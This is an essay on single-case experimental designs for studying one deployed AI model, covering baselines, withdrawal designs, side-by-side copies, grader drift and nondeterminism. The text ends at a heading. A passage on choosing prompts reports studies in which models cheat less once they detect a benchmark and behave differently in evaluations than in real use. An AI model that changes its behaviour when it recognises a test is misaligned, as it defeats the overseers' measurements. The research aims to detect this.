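# Single-case experimental designs for studying one deployed AI model

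## How single-case experiments work and what a deployed model consists of

A single-case experimental design tests whether an intervention changed the behavior of one subject, called the case. The researcher measures the behavior repeatedly, introduces the intervention at a chosen time, and then usually withdraws it or introduces it somewhere else at another time. The researcher compares the case's behavior with the intervention to the same case's behavior without it. Psychologists, special-education researchers and rehabilitation clinicians use these designs when they are interested in one person, or when too few people share a condition to form two groups.

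The same problem comes up with AI models in daily use. Someone who adds an instruction to a company's chatbot, or gives it a new tool, wants to know whether that change altered the behavior of this particular chatbot. The general approach carries over well, but psychologists developed the methods for people. Unlike a person, a model that a company rents from a provider could be replaced with a newer version overnight.

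### The logic of the method

*Single-Subject Research* (Kelemen, Jhangiani and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1968 study in which Vance Hall and two colleagues tried to get six disruptive schoolchildren to spend more time on their work. Every ten seconds, for half an hour a day, the researchers noted whether a pupil was working. Each day's data point was the percentage of these roughly 180 observations in which the pupil was working. One pupil, Robbie, worked 25% of the time at first. When his teacher began giving him attention whenever he was working, such as a word of praise or a pat on the shoulder, the figure rose to 71%. It fell when the teacher stopped and rose again when the teacher resumed.

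Researchers write A for a run of sessions without the intervention and B for a run with it, and they call each run a phase. Robbie's study is therefore an ABAB study. The first A phase is the baseline, which researchers use to predict that Robbie will go on working about a quarter of the time if nothing changes. The B phase tests that prediction. If the baseline is stable and the data depart from the prediction once the intervention starts, the researcher has what Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations*, call a potential treatment effect. The effect is only potential because many other things could still explain the change.

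The prediction is about what Robbie would have done on those same days without the praise, which nobody can observe. Withdrawing the praise is the closest available test. His working time dropped when the praise stopped, which supports the assumption that it would have stayed low if the praise had never started. Behavior analysts call this step verification. Replication means bringing the praise back and seeing his working time rise again.

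Real data are rarely this clean. In the same textbook's approximate graph of Robbie's results (*Single-Subject Research Designs*, 2023), his second baseline is lower than the praise phase before it but higher than the first baseline. He may have kept some of the habit, or something besides the praise may have helped him, but we cannot tell which from the graph alone.

The best source for a formal definition is *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (Tate, Perdices and colleagues, 2016), which presents a reporting checklist developed through two expert surveys and a consensus meeting. It defines single-case methodology as the intensive, prospective study of an individual in which the researcher manipulates the intervention in a controlled way across a series of distinct phases and measures the target behavior repeatedly, ideally often, throughout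 all of them. By this definition, a "pre–post" study, such as running a benchmark once before a prompt change and once after it, is not a single-case experiment because it takes no repeated measurements while the intervention runs.

Tate and colleagues recognize four standard designs. In a withdrawal design, the researcher introduces the intervention, removes it and usually reintroduces it (ABA or ABAB). Many authors call this a reversal design, and the medical "N-of-1 trial" belongs to the same family. In a multiple-baseline design, the same intervention starts at different times in several series, called tiers, which may be different people, behaviors or settings. In an alternating-treatments design, the researcher switches rapidly between two or more conditions, often from one session to the next, and compares the results. In a changing-criterion design, the researcher sets a target for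 the behavior, moves it in steps and checks whether the behavior follows each step. For example, a limit on answer length might drop from 300 words to 200 to 100.

### Why a single change falls short

In an invented example, a retailer's support assistant, which runs on a rented model, keeps promising refunds that company policy does not allow. Every morning an engineer sends it the same 40 customer messages and counts the answers that contain an improper promise. The 40 messages are her probe set, and each morning's run is one session. Over six days the counts are 12, 15, 13, 11, 16 and 14. She then adds a line to the assistant's standing instructions, and the next five counts are 4, 6, 3, 5 and 4.

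The instruction probably worked, but this is an A-B study, with only one change in it, so one coincidence is enough to explain the result. For example, the provider may have replaced the underlying model that same morning. A panel of specialists identified this vulnerability to coincidence as the main weakness when it wrote standards for single-case studies for the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education body that grades education research. Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Single-Case Design Technical Documentation* that a time series is weak when a critic needs only one plausible event at about the time of the intervention to explain the result. Tate and colleagues class the A-B design as quasi-experimental for much the same reason.

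The engineer may have a further problem if she acted because of an unusually bad week. A week like that tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever anybody does, which statisticians call regression toward the mean. Six baseline counts protect her better than one would, because she can compare an unusual count with the others.

Suppose the engineer now deletes the instruction and the counts climb back to about 13, then restores it and they fall again. An outside cause would have to appear, disappear and reappear with the instruction. If a stray event big enough to matter has a 1 in 20 chance of coinciding with any given phase change, three such coincidences have a 1 in 8,000 chance, provided that they are independent. If the provider releases updates on Mondays and the engineer also changes phases on Mondays, the coincidences have a common cause and their probabilities can't be multiplied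 this way. Slocum and colleagues similarly require the starting times in multiple-baseline designs to be far enough apart that no single event could plausibly produce the change in more than one tier.

The usual standard therefore requires three demonstrations of the effect at three different points in time. An ABAB design, with three phase changes, meets this standard, but an ABA design, with two, does not. A multiple-baseline design meets it if three tiers begin the intervention on three different dates.

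Kratochwill and colleagues conceded that there was "no formal basis" for requiring three demonstrations of an effect, and described the number as a norm that had grown up in articles and textbooks. Lanovaz and Primiani (2022), in *Waiting for baseline stability in single-case designs*, argue more broadly that many recommendations in the published standards for these designs do not come from the research literature. It seems best to treat three as the point where specialists have agreed to stop suspecting coincidence. Two clean demonstrations still provide some evidence, and reaching three adds little if the results are inconsistent and the baseline is drifting.

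### How many sessions, and the dispute about it

The 2010 panel also set minimums for phases and data points. The Clearinghouse has revised them since, most recently in What Works Clearinghouse's *Procedures and Standards Handbook, Version 5.0* (2022), which its page of handbooks lists as the current standard. These are the requirements for the top rating, with the lower rating and the exceptions at the foot:

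| | 2010 standards | Version 5.0 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Four phases, five data points in each | Four phases, six data points in the first baseline and five in each later phase |
| Multiple-baseline | Six phases (three tiers), five data points in each | Six phases, six data points in each tier's baseline and five in each later phase |
| Alternating-treatments | Five repetitions of the alternating sequence | Five data points per condition, and at most two in a row from one condition unless the order is fully random |
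| Changing-criterion | At least three different criteria | At least three criterion changes, with six data points in the first baseline |
| Lower rating, "with reservations" (withdrawal and multiple-baseline) | At least three data points per phase | At least three data points per phase |
| Exceptions | Reviewers in a topic area may set a lower minimum | None by topic; any phase of three or more identical data points is long enough |

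Both versions require the researcher to decide when the conditions change, and this requirement matters more than any of these numbers. A study that uses a provider's own update as the intervention therefore cannot meet the standards, however sharply the counts shift. Both versions also require a second person to score at least a fifth of the observations. The two scorers must agree at least 80% of the time or reach 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance.

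Version 5.0 adds two checks for studies being considered for the top rating. The first is for a baseline that was already improving before the intervention began, and the second is for a behavior that does not return when the intervention is withdrawn. Both use a statistic called "nonoverlap of all pairs". To check the baseline, the reviewer pairs each of its last three data points with each earlier one and calculates the share of pairs in which the later point is better, counting ties as half. A share above 0.85 is a sign of a trend.

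The engineer's baseline passes easily. Her first three counts were 12, 15 and 13, and her last three were 11, 16 and 14. Fewer improper promises is better, and the later count is lower in four of the nine pairs, which gives 0.44, well below the cut-off of 0.85. If the same six counts had come in falling order, the later count would have been lower in all nine pairs, and the drop after the instruction could have been the continuation of an earlier decline. The test is coarse with the minimum of six data points, because a baseline passes with seven of the nine pairs and fails with eight. The Clearinghouse calls the cut-off "relatively arbitrary and novel" and intends it to catch only egregious cases.

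Special-education researchers had by then objected to the five-point rule itself. Harris, Stevenson and Kauffman (2019) argued against version 4.0 of the handbook in *Negative Effects of Minimum Requirements for Data Points in Multiple Baseline Designs*, a position statement adopted by the research division of the Council for Exceptional Children. They pointed out that for decades researchers had started with three data points and collected more only if those three were unstable. A child who cannot add fractions will score near zero on both the third test and the fifth, and school records often establish as much before the study begins. Making the child fail twice more does harm. It may also distort the result, because a bored or discouraged pupil does worse as the baseline drags on, which makes the intervention look better than it is. They also complained that journal editors rejected otherwise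 sound studies for having three or four data points in a phase.

Version 5.0 accepts three data points if they are identical, because more would probably add nothing, but otherwise raises the minimum for a first baseline from five to six. It also removes exceptions by topic, which Harris and colleagues had disliked because nobody could know in advance what a review team would allow.

The argument that a long baseline harms the pupil mostly does not apply to an AI model. A model that starts each conversation afresh does not get bored by repeated refund requests, and another session costs little. But if the assistant is misleading real customers, a long baseline prolongs the harm to them, much like the dangerous behaviors that Harris and colleagues think nobody should prolong for the sake of a baseline. Otherwise, most experimenters can collect more than the minimum of five or six data points.

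An experimenter studying an AI model should be wary of the exception for identical data points. A model on fixed settings may well return the same score three times within ten minutes. Those scores are good evidence of how much the behavior varies from run to run, but not of what the provider will do later in the week. A baseline for a deployed model therefore has to sample days as well as runs. No version of the Clearinghouse's standards needed to include this requirement, because schoolchildren cannot complete six sessions in an hour.

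### The parts of a deployed model

So far "the model" has stood for whatever answers the engineer's messages. That is the right unit to study, but it has many parts, and they answer to different people. The deployed model is the whole system that produces a reply:

| Part | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numerical parameters that turn input into output | The provider; the experimenter only if she runs her own copy or has a fine-tuned version made |
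| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every conversation | The developer of the application; in a provider's own chat app, the provider |
| Settings | For example, how much chance enters the choice of words, or how long the model may reason before it answers | The caller, within the range on offer; the provider, for anything the caller leaves at its default |
| Memory | Notes, files or past conversations that the model can draw on later | The model itself as it works; users who edit or delete entries; whoever designs the store |
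| Tools | Search engines, databases and other programs the model can call | The developer, who picks them; the tools' owners, who can alter what they return |
| Filters | Separate checks that block or rewrite requests and answers | The provider; the developer, who may add more |
| Serving software | The programs that run the weights and route each request to a machine | The provider, or the experimenter if she hosts the model herself |

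The retailer's engineer controls the system prompt, some of the settings and the choice of tools. Everything else can change without her involvement. She reaches the model through an endpoint, the named address at which the provider serves it, and the provider can change what it serves there while keeping the same name. Many providers also offer snapshots, dated versions of the model that they say they will keep fixed. Snapshots are well worth using, but the promise is about the model version, and the filters and serving software may still change.

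In an experiment, a version update is any change to the deployed model that the experimenter did not make, whether or not anyone announced it. Examples include new weights, a stricter filter, and a search tool that starts to rank its results differently. An experimenter can avoid most of these updates by downloading an openly available model and running it on her own machine, where she controls every component in the table. Her results then describe her own installation, and they apply to a commercial service only as far as the two are alike.

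### Rival explanations for a change

Methodologists have standard names for the factors that can be mistaken for an effect of the intervention. The names come from research on people, and how much each factor matters is different for a deployed model.

History is an outside event during the study that could have produced the observed change, such as the provider installing new weights on the same morning that the engineer adds her instruction. Kratochwill and colleagues consider history typically the most important threat to any time series. It is an even more serious threat for a rented model because a version update can replace the model being studied, whereas a pupil whose parents divorce during a study is affected by the event but is still the same person.

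Maturation is change that comes from the case's own continued operation. An assistant with a memory may handle refunds better in its sixth week simply because it has accumulated notes on past customers. Unlike a child, a model with fixed weights and no memory does not mature, so its experimenter can rule out this threat.

A testing effect occurs when taking a test changes later scores on it. An assistant that stores past conversations may have saved the 40 probe messages by the third morning, and may draw on those stored conversations when it answers.

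Slocum and colleagues separate these three by what each depends on: maturation depends on elapsed time, testing on the number of sessions, and history on particular dates. A pupil who has one session a day accumulates sessions and days at the same rate, so the distinction can seem unimportant in a school. It matters more with a model, because many sessions can fit into one day. An engineer who runs fifty sessions in an afternoon learns a lot about the effects of repeated testing but almost nothing about maturation or history.

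Instrumentation is a change in the measuring procedure that looks like a change in the case. Human observers gradually change what they count as "working". If the engineer uses a second language model to grade the answers and the provider updates that model halfway through the experiment, the same answer can pass before the update and fail afterward.

Carryover is an effect of one condition that persists into the next. Suppose that in the retailer's study, the assistant wrote "do not offer refunds" into its memory while the new instruction was in place. The note would remain after the engineer deleted the instruction and keep the counts low through the second A phase. The engineer could not then tell whether the instruction had a lasting effect, or had no effect and some other change lowered the counts. The Clearinghouse calls one form of carryover a "residual treatment effect" and does not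 pass a finding when this is reasonably likely.

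## When to study one model over time and when to compare copies side by side

The engineer in the refund example could have avoided most of these rival explanations by comparing copies of her assistant side by side. Psychologists measure one person in successive phases because they cannot copy that person, but she can run as many copies of her assistant as she likes. If each conversation starts afresh, she can send each of the 40 messages twice within the same minute, once with the new instruction and once without it. She would then need a reason to spend weeks on baselines and withdrawals instead.

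It is usually better to test an instruction by comparing copies side by side, because a before-and-after comparison also picks up any model update made at the same time. Suppose an operator adds an instruction that prevents 4 improper promises a day, and that same morning the provider installs new weights that prevent another 6. Her daily count falls from 14 to 4, and she credits the instruction with all 10. If she had run copies with and without the instruction side by side, they would have given 14 and 10 before the update and 8 and 4 after it, a difference of 4 each time. If the count without the instruction moves from b₁ to b₂ and the instruction changes it by e, the before-and-after comparison yields e + (b₂ − b₁) and the side-by-side comparison yields e.

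An unusually bad week cancels out in the same way, and so does a change in the grading model, as long as one grader scores both versions at the same time. There is no carryover, because nothing passes from one conversation to the next.

The cancellation works only if the event affects both versions equally. If the updated model never promises improper refunds, both counts drop to zero, so the difference between them is zero too. That difference is correct for that day, but an average over the days before and after the update describes neither model. The engineer should also send both versions through the same account, in random order, because a gradual update may reach one account before another.

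### Random assignment with real users

A real customer can receive only one version, so the experimenter assigns customers at random and compares the two groups. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft engineers ran such tests on the models that suggest edits while a programmer types. They drew a small random share of eligible users, split them equally between the old and new systems and held everything else constant. Most tests ran for at least a week, so that no weekday dominated. The engineers averaged most measures per user and checked that each group had its intended share of users. In one test, replacing two of the three models behind the suggestions with a single model cut the time to display a suggestion by 6.77%.

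The engineers did not multiply the gains from successive tests into a total, because the tests had different users, dates and comparison systems. Random assignment supports comparisons only within a test.

A standard argument for single-case methods also doesn't apply when a model can be copied. *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (2023) explains that an ordinary randomized trial yields conclusions about a population and cannot tell one patient whether a treatment works for them. N-of-1 trials are designed to find that out. Two copies of one deployed model are the same individual, so a randomized comparison between them already gives results about that individual.

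### Where copies are unavailable or misleading

A journalist studying a bank's chatbot can query only the version the bank is currently running. She can randomize anything in her own messages, such as whether she mentions her age. But she can't compare old and new versions of the bank's system prompt and filters side by side, because she loses access to the old ones when the bank replaces them. If the chatbot has an account-wide setting, such as a memory feature, she can switch it on and off over several weeks, which is a withdrawal design. A second account would be an imperfect copy because it would have a different history.

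Some changes reach every user at once. A company that rewrites the help pages its assistant searches may be unable to show half its customers the old pages. It then has no untreated group for comparison, so its best option is to restore the old pages for a planned period.

Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools, are harder to copy because their surroundings change as they work. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) copied agents that repair software. Gonuguntla stopped runs 30% or 70% of the way through, re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment), restored the message history and let a different model continue. The reconstruction was exact in 707 of 708 branches. Each branch had a control in which the original model continued instead.

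Even with the setting meant to remove chance from word choice, identical copies of the smaller model departed from the original run in 90–96% of cases, while about half the copies of the larger model never did. Without these copies as controls, an experimenter would have attributed such differences to the switch. Early switches did have an effect of their own, changing the next action in 74–77% of cases, compared with 6–35% for the controls.

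This kind of cloning requires the agent's whole environment to run inside a container. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) uses similar matched runs, with the same task, starting state and scheduled faults, to isolate the effect of a tool's interface. Cloning doesn't work for an agent that has spent a month emailing suppliers, because the suppliers can't be copied and re-executing the agent's actions would send the emails again.

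Copies can also affect each other. Suppose a delivery company has 100 slots a day and more requests than it can fill. It tests a faster booking agent on half its customers, and the new agent books 70 slots while the old one books 30. The new agent appears to more than double bookings, but the total would still be 100 if every customer used it. Two versions that write to a shared memory interfere in a similar way.

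Technology firms have long faced this problem. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) give the example of a ride-hailing platform that tests a new pricing algorithm on some of a city's drivers, whose behavior then changes conditions for the rest. The usual remedy is to treat the city as one unit and switch the whole city between the old and new algorithms at random times. Bojinov and colleagues connect this "switchback" design to psychologists' studies of single units.

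Studying one model over time risks carryover, where the effects of one period last into the next. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) points out that if a feature takes a week to work, the gaps between switches must last at least a week and the experiment may take months. In *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) scored six designs under different kinds of simulated interference and found no overall winner. Assigning individual users did best when interference was weak, assigning whole clusters did best when users shared exposure, and switchbacks did best when carryover dominated. That last result seems to conflict with the warning about carryover, and the two are probably compatible only where each period is long enough for the previous period's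 effects to fade. The scores also depend on weights that Shekhar and Howard set by hand.

### Users who change what they ask

Even a clean randomized test may measure something other than what the experimenter intended. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which people ask one of two models to draft a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time. The better model's draft is excellent 80% of the time and the other's only 10%, and people who get an excellent draft come back with a difficult request. On difficult requests, the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%.

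In the second round, the better model gets 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the weaker model gets 10 difficult and 80 routine. The better model succeeds on 72.2% of its requests and the weaker one on 83.3%. Over both rounds, the better model averages about 81% and the weaker one about 87%, even though the better model does at least as well on every type of request.

Both figures are correct. A fixed probe set shows which version handles the same requests better, and a live test shows what success rate the company will record after launch. Comparing phases over time has the same problem if the data come from live traffic, so the problem is not a reason to prefer phases to side-by-side copies. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the results for each type. The analysis assumes that users do not influence one another.

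The choice of design then depends mostly on what the experimenter can copy:

| Situation | Suitable design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The change goes into the request, and each conversation starts afresh | Side by side on a probe set, in random order | Outside events affect both versions |
| Real users, each with their own conversations | Random assignment of users, plus a probe set | Users may change what they ask |
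| An agent in a world the experimenter can rebuild | Matched copies, with same-version controls | Identical copies can diverge by themselves |
| An agent with live surroundings | Withdrawal, or staggered starts in several agents if the change cannot be undone | Only one history of each agent exists |
| Versions compete for a shared resource | Switch the whole system back and forth | Only one version is active at a time |
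| A reversible change that reaches every user, or an account-wide setting | Withdrawal | No simultaneous comparison is available |
| A provider's update that has already replaced the old version | No experiment; only a before-and-after record | The experimenter controlled neither the change nor its date |

### Choosing the case

Each of these designs requires the researcher to decide what counts as the case, which could be the weights, the deployed model, a conversation or an agent.

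For a product such as the support assistant, the case should be the deployed model, since that is what customers use and engineers change. In one test, the Copilot engineers kept the weights fixed and changed only the editing software, so that suggestions a programmer had ignored would not reappear. Users dismissed 22.40% fewer suggestions, a result that defining the case as the weights could not account for.

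The weights are a sensible choice of case if the experimenter runs her own copy of the model and changes only the weights, for example by fine-tuning. A conversation is the case if the intervention happens inside it, as when a user gives a reminder at the thirtieth message to see whether later answers improve. If an agent has a lasting memory, the case includes that memory and the agent's surroundings, because two agents with identical weights may behave differently after a month of separate work.

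The design also determines what counts as one data point. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, a single response, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or manipulates. When the engineer adds her instruction on the seventh morning, she changes the condition for a whole day, so her eleven sessions are eleven data points, even though they contain 440 answers. When she runs both versions side by side in fresh conversations, she sets the condition separately for each request, so each pair of answers can count as a data point.

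### Ten thousand answers are not ten thousand subjects

Answers from a model are easy to collect, but they are all measurements of one participant. Suppose the engineer collects 10,000 independent answers and 35% contain an improper promise. The standard error is the square root of 0.35 × 0.65 / 10,000, or about 0.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points. This is a precise estimate of how often this deployed model makes improper promises on these messages at this time.

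Ten thousand answers from one assistant give a very imprecise estimate of the average rate across AI support assistants. If the true rate varies between assistants with a standard deviation of 10 points, the squared standard error of that average is approximately 10²/m + 0.5², where m is the number of assistants and 0.5 points is the sampling error from all 10,000 answers together. With one assistant, the standard error is about 10 points, and another 90,000 answers would barely reduce it. Spreading the same 10,000 answers over ten assistants reduces it to about 3.2 points.

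Lin calls the mistake pseudoreplication and advises treating results from fewer than about five models as essentially descriptive. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) says that answers from fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's output, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. Even ten models may amount to fewer than ten independent subjects, because developers derive some models from others, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes.

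Studying one model still makes sense for the engineer, because her own assistant is the whole population she wants to learn about. Someone who wants a broader conclusion can repeat the study on several assistants and combine the results. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2024) describes this approach for trials on individual patients.

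The model must also generate each of the 10,000 answers separately. Lin warns that some research software stores replies and returns the same one when it receives an identical request, so the engineer may have 10,000 copies of a single answer.

The format of the conversation can also make trials less independent, in a less obvious way. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024) presents a software package for running psychology experiments on language models. The package can run each trial in its own conversation, or run many trials in a single conversation, where every earlier question and answer becomes part of the input to the next trial. In the paper's example, a model completes sentences about people with invented names, such as Pelcra and Steban, and the experimenter records whether it writes "he" or "she". If the trials share a conversation, the model's input for Steban includes its choice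 for Pelcra.

If the engineer puts all 40 messages into one conversation, an early refusal may affect the later answers. If answers in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, her 40 answers carry about as much information as four or five independent ones, by the standard formula 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.2). One trial per conversation is therefore the better default. Running many trials in one conversation makes sense for replicating a human experiment exactly or studying how earlier trials affect later ones, but each conversation then counts as one unit.

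### A case study is not a single-case experiment

A detailed case study of one model may be mistaken for a single-case experiment. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) examines an 86-turn conversation with a commercial model in December 2025. Lee labeled each turn as normal performance, a refusal in which the model claimed it was unable to help, or commentary by the model on its own role. The model readily analyzed other companies but repeatedly said it could not judge its own provider. Most turns were normal performance until about turn 30, after which refusals and self-commentary became more common.

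Lee suggests that the accumulated conversation biased the model toward refusal. But questions about the provider also became more frequent as the conversation went on, and the record can't rule out this simpler explanation. Lee chose the material partly because it contained refusals that seemed to harden over time, and pressed the model on its contradictions throughout. The study is repeated observation without a planned intervention, and Lee describes it as exploratory and disclaims any causal conclusion.

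A researcher could easily test this with an experiment by opening many fresh conversations, loading the first 60 turns into half of them, and asking them all the same question about the provider. To study a single conversation instead, the researcher could mix questions about the provider with matched questions about another company, in an order randomized beforehand. If the model still refused the provider questions more often in later turns, accumulation would be a better explanation than topic.

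Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that applies a named single-case design to a deployed model. The searches did not cover psychology journals, so such studies may exist. Two related papers use other methods. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) is described as a "single-subject" study, but it is a researcher's account of their own interaction with a language model. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) tests interventions on models, but it runs the same 50 tasks under six matched conditions, with no phases over time.

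The second approach probably explains much of the gap, since researchers who can rerun a task under every condition have little need for a baseline. The nearest precedents are switchback experiments on other software, such as the ride-hailing platform's pricing algorithm. Anyone who runs a withdrawal or multiple-baseline study on a language model will have to take the minimum numbers of sessions from research on people, and will have no published example to check them against.

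## Choosing the measure and recording a baseline

Suppose the retailer's engineer has dealt with the refunds and now finds that her assistant agrees with customers who are wrong. A customer writes that his kettle's warranty covers limescale and asks how to claim. The warranty excludes limescale, but the assistant tells him which form to fill in. The engineer blames the help pages the assistant searches and wants to rewrite them. The assistant uses the same pages in every conversation, so she cannot run the old and new versions side by side and has to study the assistant over time.

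She will send the assistant the same 200 messages every day, each containing a false claim, and record the percentage of claims it agrees with. In a trial run, it agreed with about 30%. She has to settle most of the details before the first session, because changing a rule halfway through would invalidate the comparison between phases.

### Defining the behavior

It can be hard to decide whether a real answer counts as "agreeing with a false claim". "Yes, and here is the form" plainly does. But the assistant may write "Claims usually take five days", which takes the false claim for granted without mentioning limescale. Or it may say yes in the first line and correct itself in the fourth.

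The engineer counts an answer as agreement if it states or assumes that the false claim is true and never corrects it. An answer that only asks a question or offers to check does not count. If a filter blocks the answer, she counts it as no agreement and logs it separately. If a request fails for technical reasons, she resends it up to three times.

To test this rule, she and a colleague separately label the same 100 answers from the trial run. They discuss the ones they disagree about, tighten the rule's wording and label 100 new ones. The Clearinghouse standards accept either 80% agreement or 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, but these are not equally strict. Two people who each marked 30% of the answers at random would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of them. Kappa divides the graders' agreement above 58% by the remaining 42%, so 80% agreement gives (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52, which falls short of 0.60.

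Percentage agreement between graders becomes even less useful if the new pages work. Once the assistant agrees with only 10% of the claims, two graders marking answers at random at that rate would agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time, enough to meet the 80% standard. The engineer should use kappa and check it in every phase.

### Choosing the prompts

Real customers' messages make better prompts than invented ones because they contain the mistakes customers actually make. The engineer can draw 200 messages at random from those that contain a false claim and remove the personal details. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a similar approach to testing new models that starts with de-identified conversations from a recent deployment.

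The claims also have to stay false. If the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60 during the study, a customer who says "I have 60 days" is now right, and the assistant's agreement is no longer an error. She should avoid claims about anything the company expects to change. Sending a few dozen true claims each day and scoring them separately also helps, because an assistant that starts contradicting everybody would look like a success on the 200 false claims alone.

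A model may also recognize that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was in an evaluation.

A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for behavior that stays the same whether or not the model recognizes the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in safety evaluations and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Giving it the correct objective and giving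 it an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

If the assistant treats every session as a test, every measurement may be too high or too low, but comparing phases can still be informative. A change midway through the study in how the assistant responds to tests is a more serious problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that put two Claude models in a setting that tempted them to cheat. With one added line announcing a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

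If a provider replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 during a study, prompts with that line would therefore show a drop of 46 points, and prompts without it would show a drop of 23. The engineer should keep anything that looks like a test out of her prompts, and send them through the same route as customers' messages rather than in one burst. She can also occasionally grade a sample of real conversations by the same rule. If the assistant agrees with 30% of the false claims in her sessions and 50% of those from customers, her probe set is a poor guide to its ordinary behavior.

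### Sampling settings and identical requests

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, when the model always takes the most probable token, the same request often produces different answers.

The reason is that computers round the numbers in these calculations to a limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a different result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

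A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason rented models give varying answers at temperature zero. Running the same batch twice gives exactly the same results, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see or control.

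Most of these differences are too small to matter unless two candidate words are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the answers from two runs diverged at one word. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, while no model's standard deviation on the MATH500 benchmark exceeded 1.6 points. Long chains of reasoning are especially sensitive to these changes in setup because an early difference can alter everything that follows.

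The engineer's measure is closer to the one in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), which is whether a model refuses a request. In three small models, changing the batch conditions changed about 0.16% of results, counted after a manual check. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, which would be at most about five answers on 200 prompts.

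An experimenter who runs her own model can remove this source of variation. Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, and 22 of them changed again under standard serving software. None changed under software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. Someone who rents a model usually can't make this change. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) explains that even requests sent one at a time can get different answers, because a server may reuse stored computations for text it has recently processed. This reuse is likely because every request begins with the assistant's standing instructions.

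The engineer therefore gains little from temperature zero, and she would be measuring a setting her customers never get. She should use the live assistant's settings, including the temperature, the limit on answer length and the amount of reasoning, and write them into every request instead of relying on defaults. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend ordinary random sampling with repeated runs and error bars, where the budget allows.

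Rounding still has some effect at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding noticeably shifts token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but barely affects those near 0 or 1. The effect is therefore to be expected mainly on prompts where the assistant's answers vary from run to run.

### Fixing the grader

Grading 200 answers a day by hand is tedious, so the engineer has a second language model grade them using her written rule and some labeled examples.

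Suppose the provider updates this grader midway through the study, while the assistant's true rate stays at 30%. Before the update, the grader correctly flags 95% of the real agreements and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers, so it reports 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32%. After the update, it correctly flags 80% and wrongly flags 2%, so the reported rate falls to about 25%. The assistant therefore appears to have improved by nearly 7 points.

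The remedy is to store every answer in full and regrade all of them at the end with one version of the grader, in random order and with the dates and phases removed. The engineer then uses the daily grades only to monitor the study's progress. If the provider has retired the original grader, she can regrade everything with its replacement. She should do the regrading in one sitting because the rounding problem also affects graders, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out.

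She can detect a change in the grader sooner by having it grade the same 100 stored answers every day. Because the answers stay the same, a lasting shift in how many it flags means the grader has changed.

Regrading does not help if the new help pages change the style of the answers in a way that misleads the grader. For example, the assistant might begin saying "You're right to ask about the warranty" before correcting the customer, and a poor grader would count that as agreement. Kadadekar's study had a similar problem. A reviewer read 63 answers whose automatic scores suggested a change in behavior and found a real change in only 17. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal counted as a change. The engineer and her colleague should therefore label perhaps 100 answers from each phase, without knowing which phase each answer comes from, and check whether the grader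 makes the same kinds of error in both.

### The noise in one session

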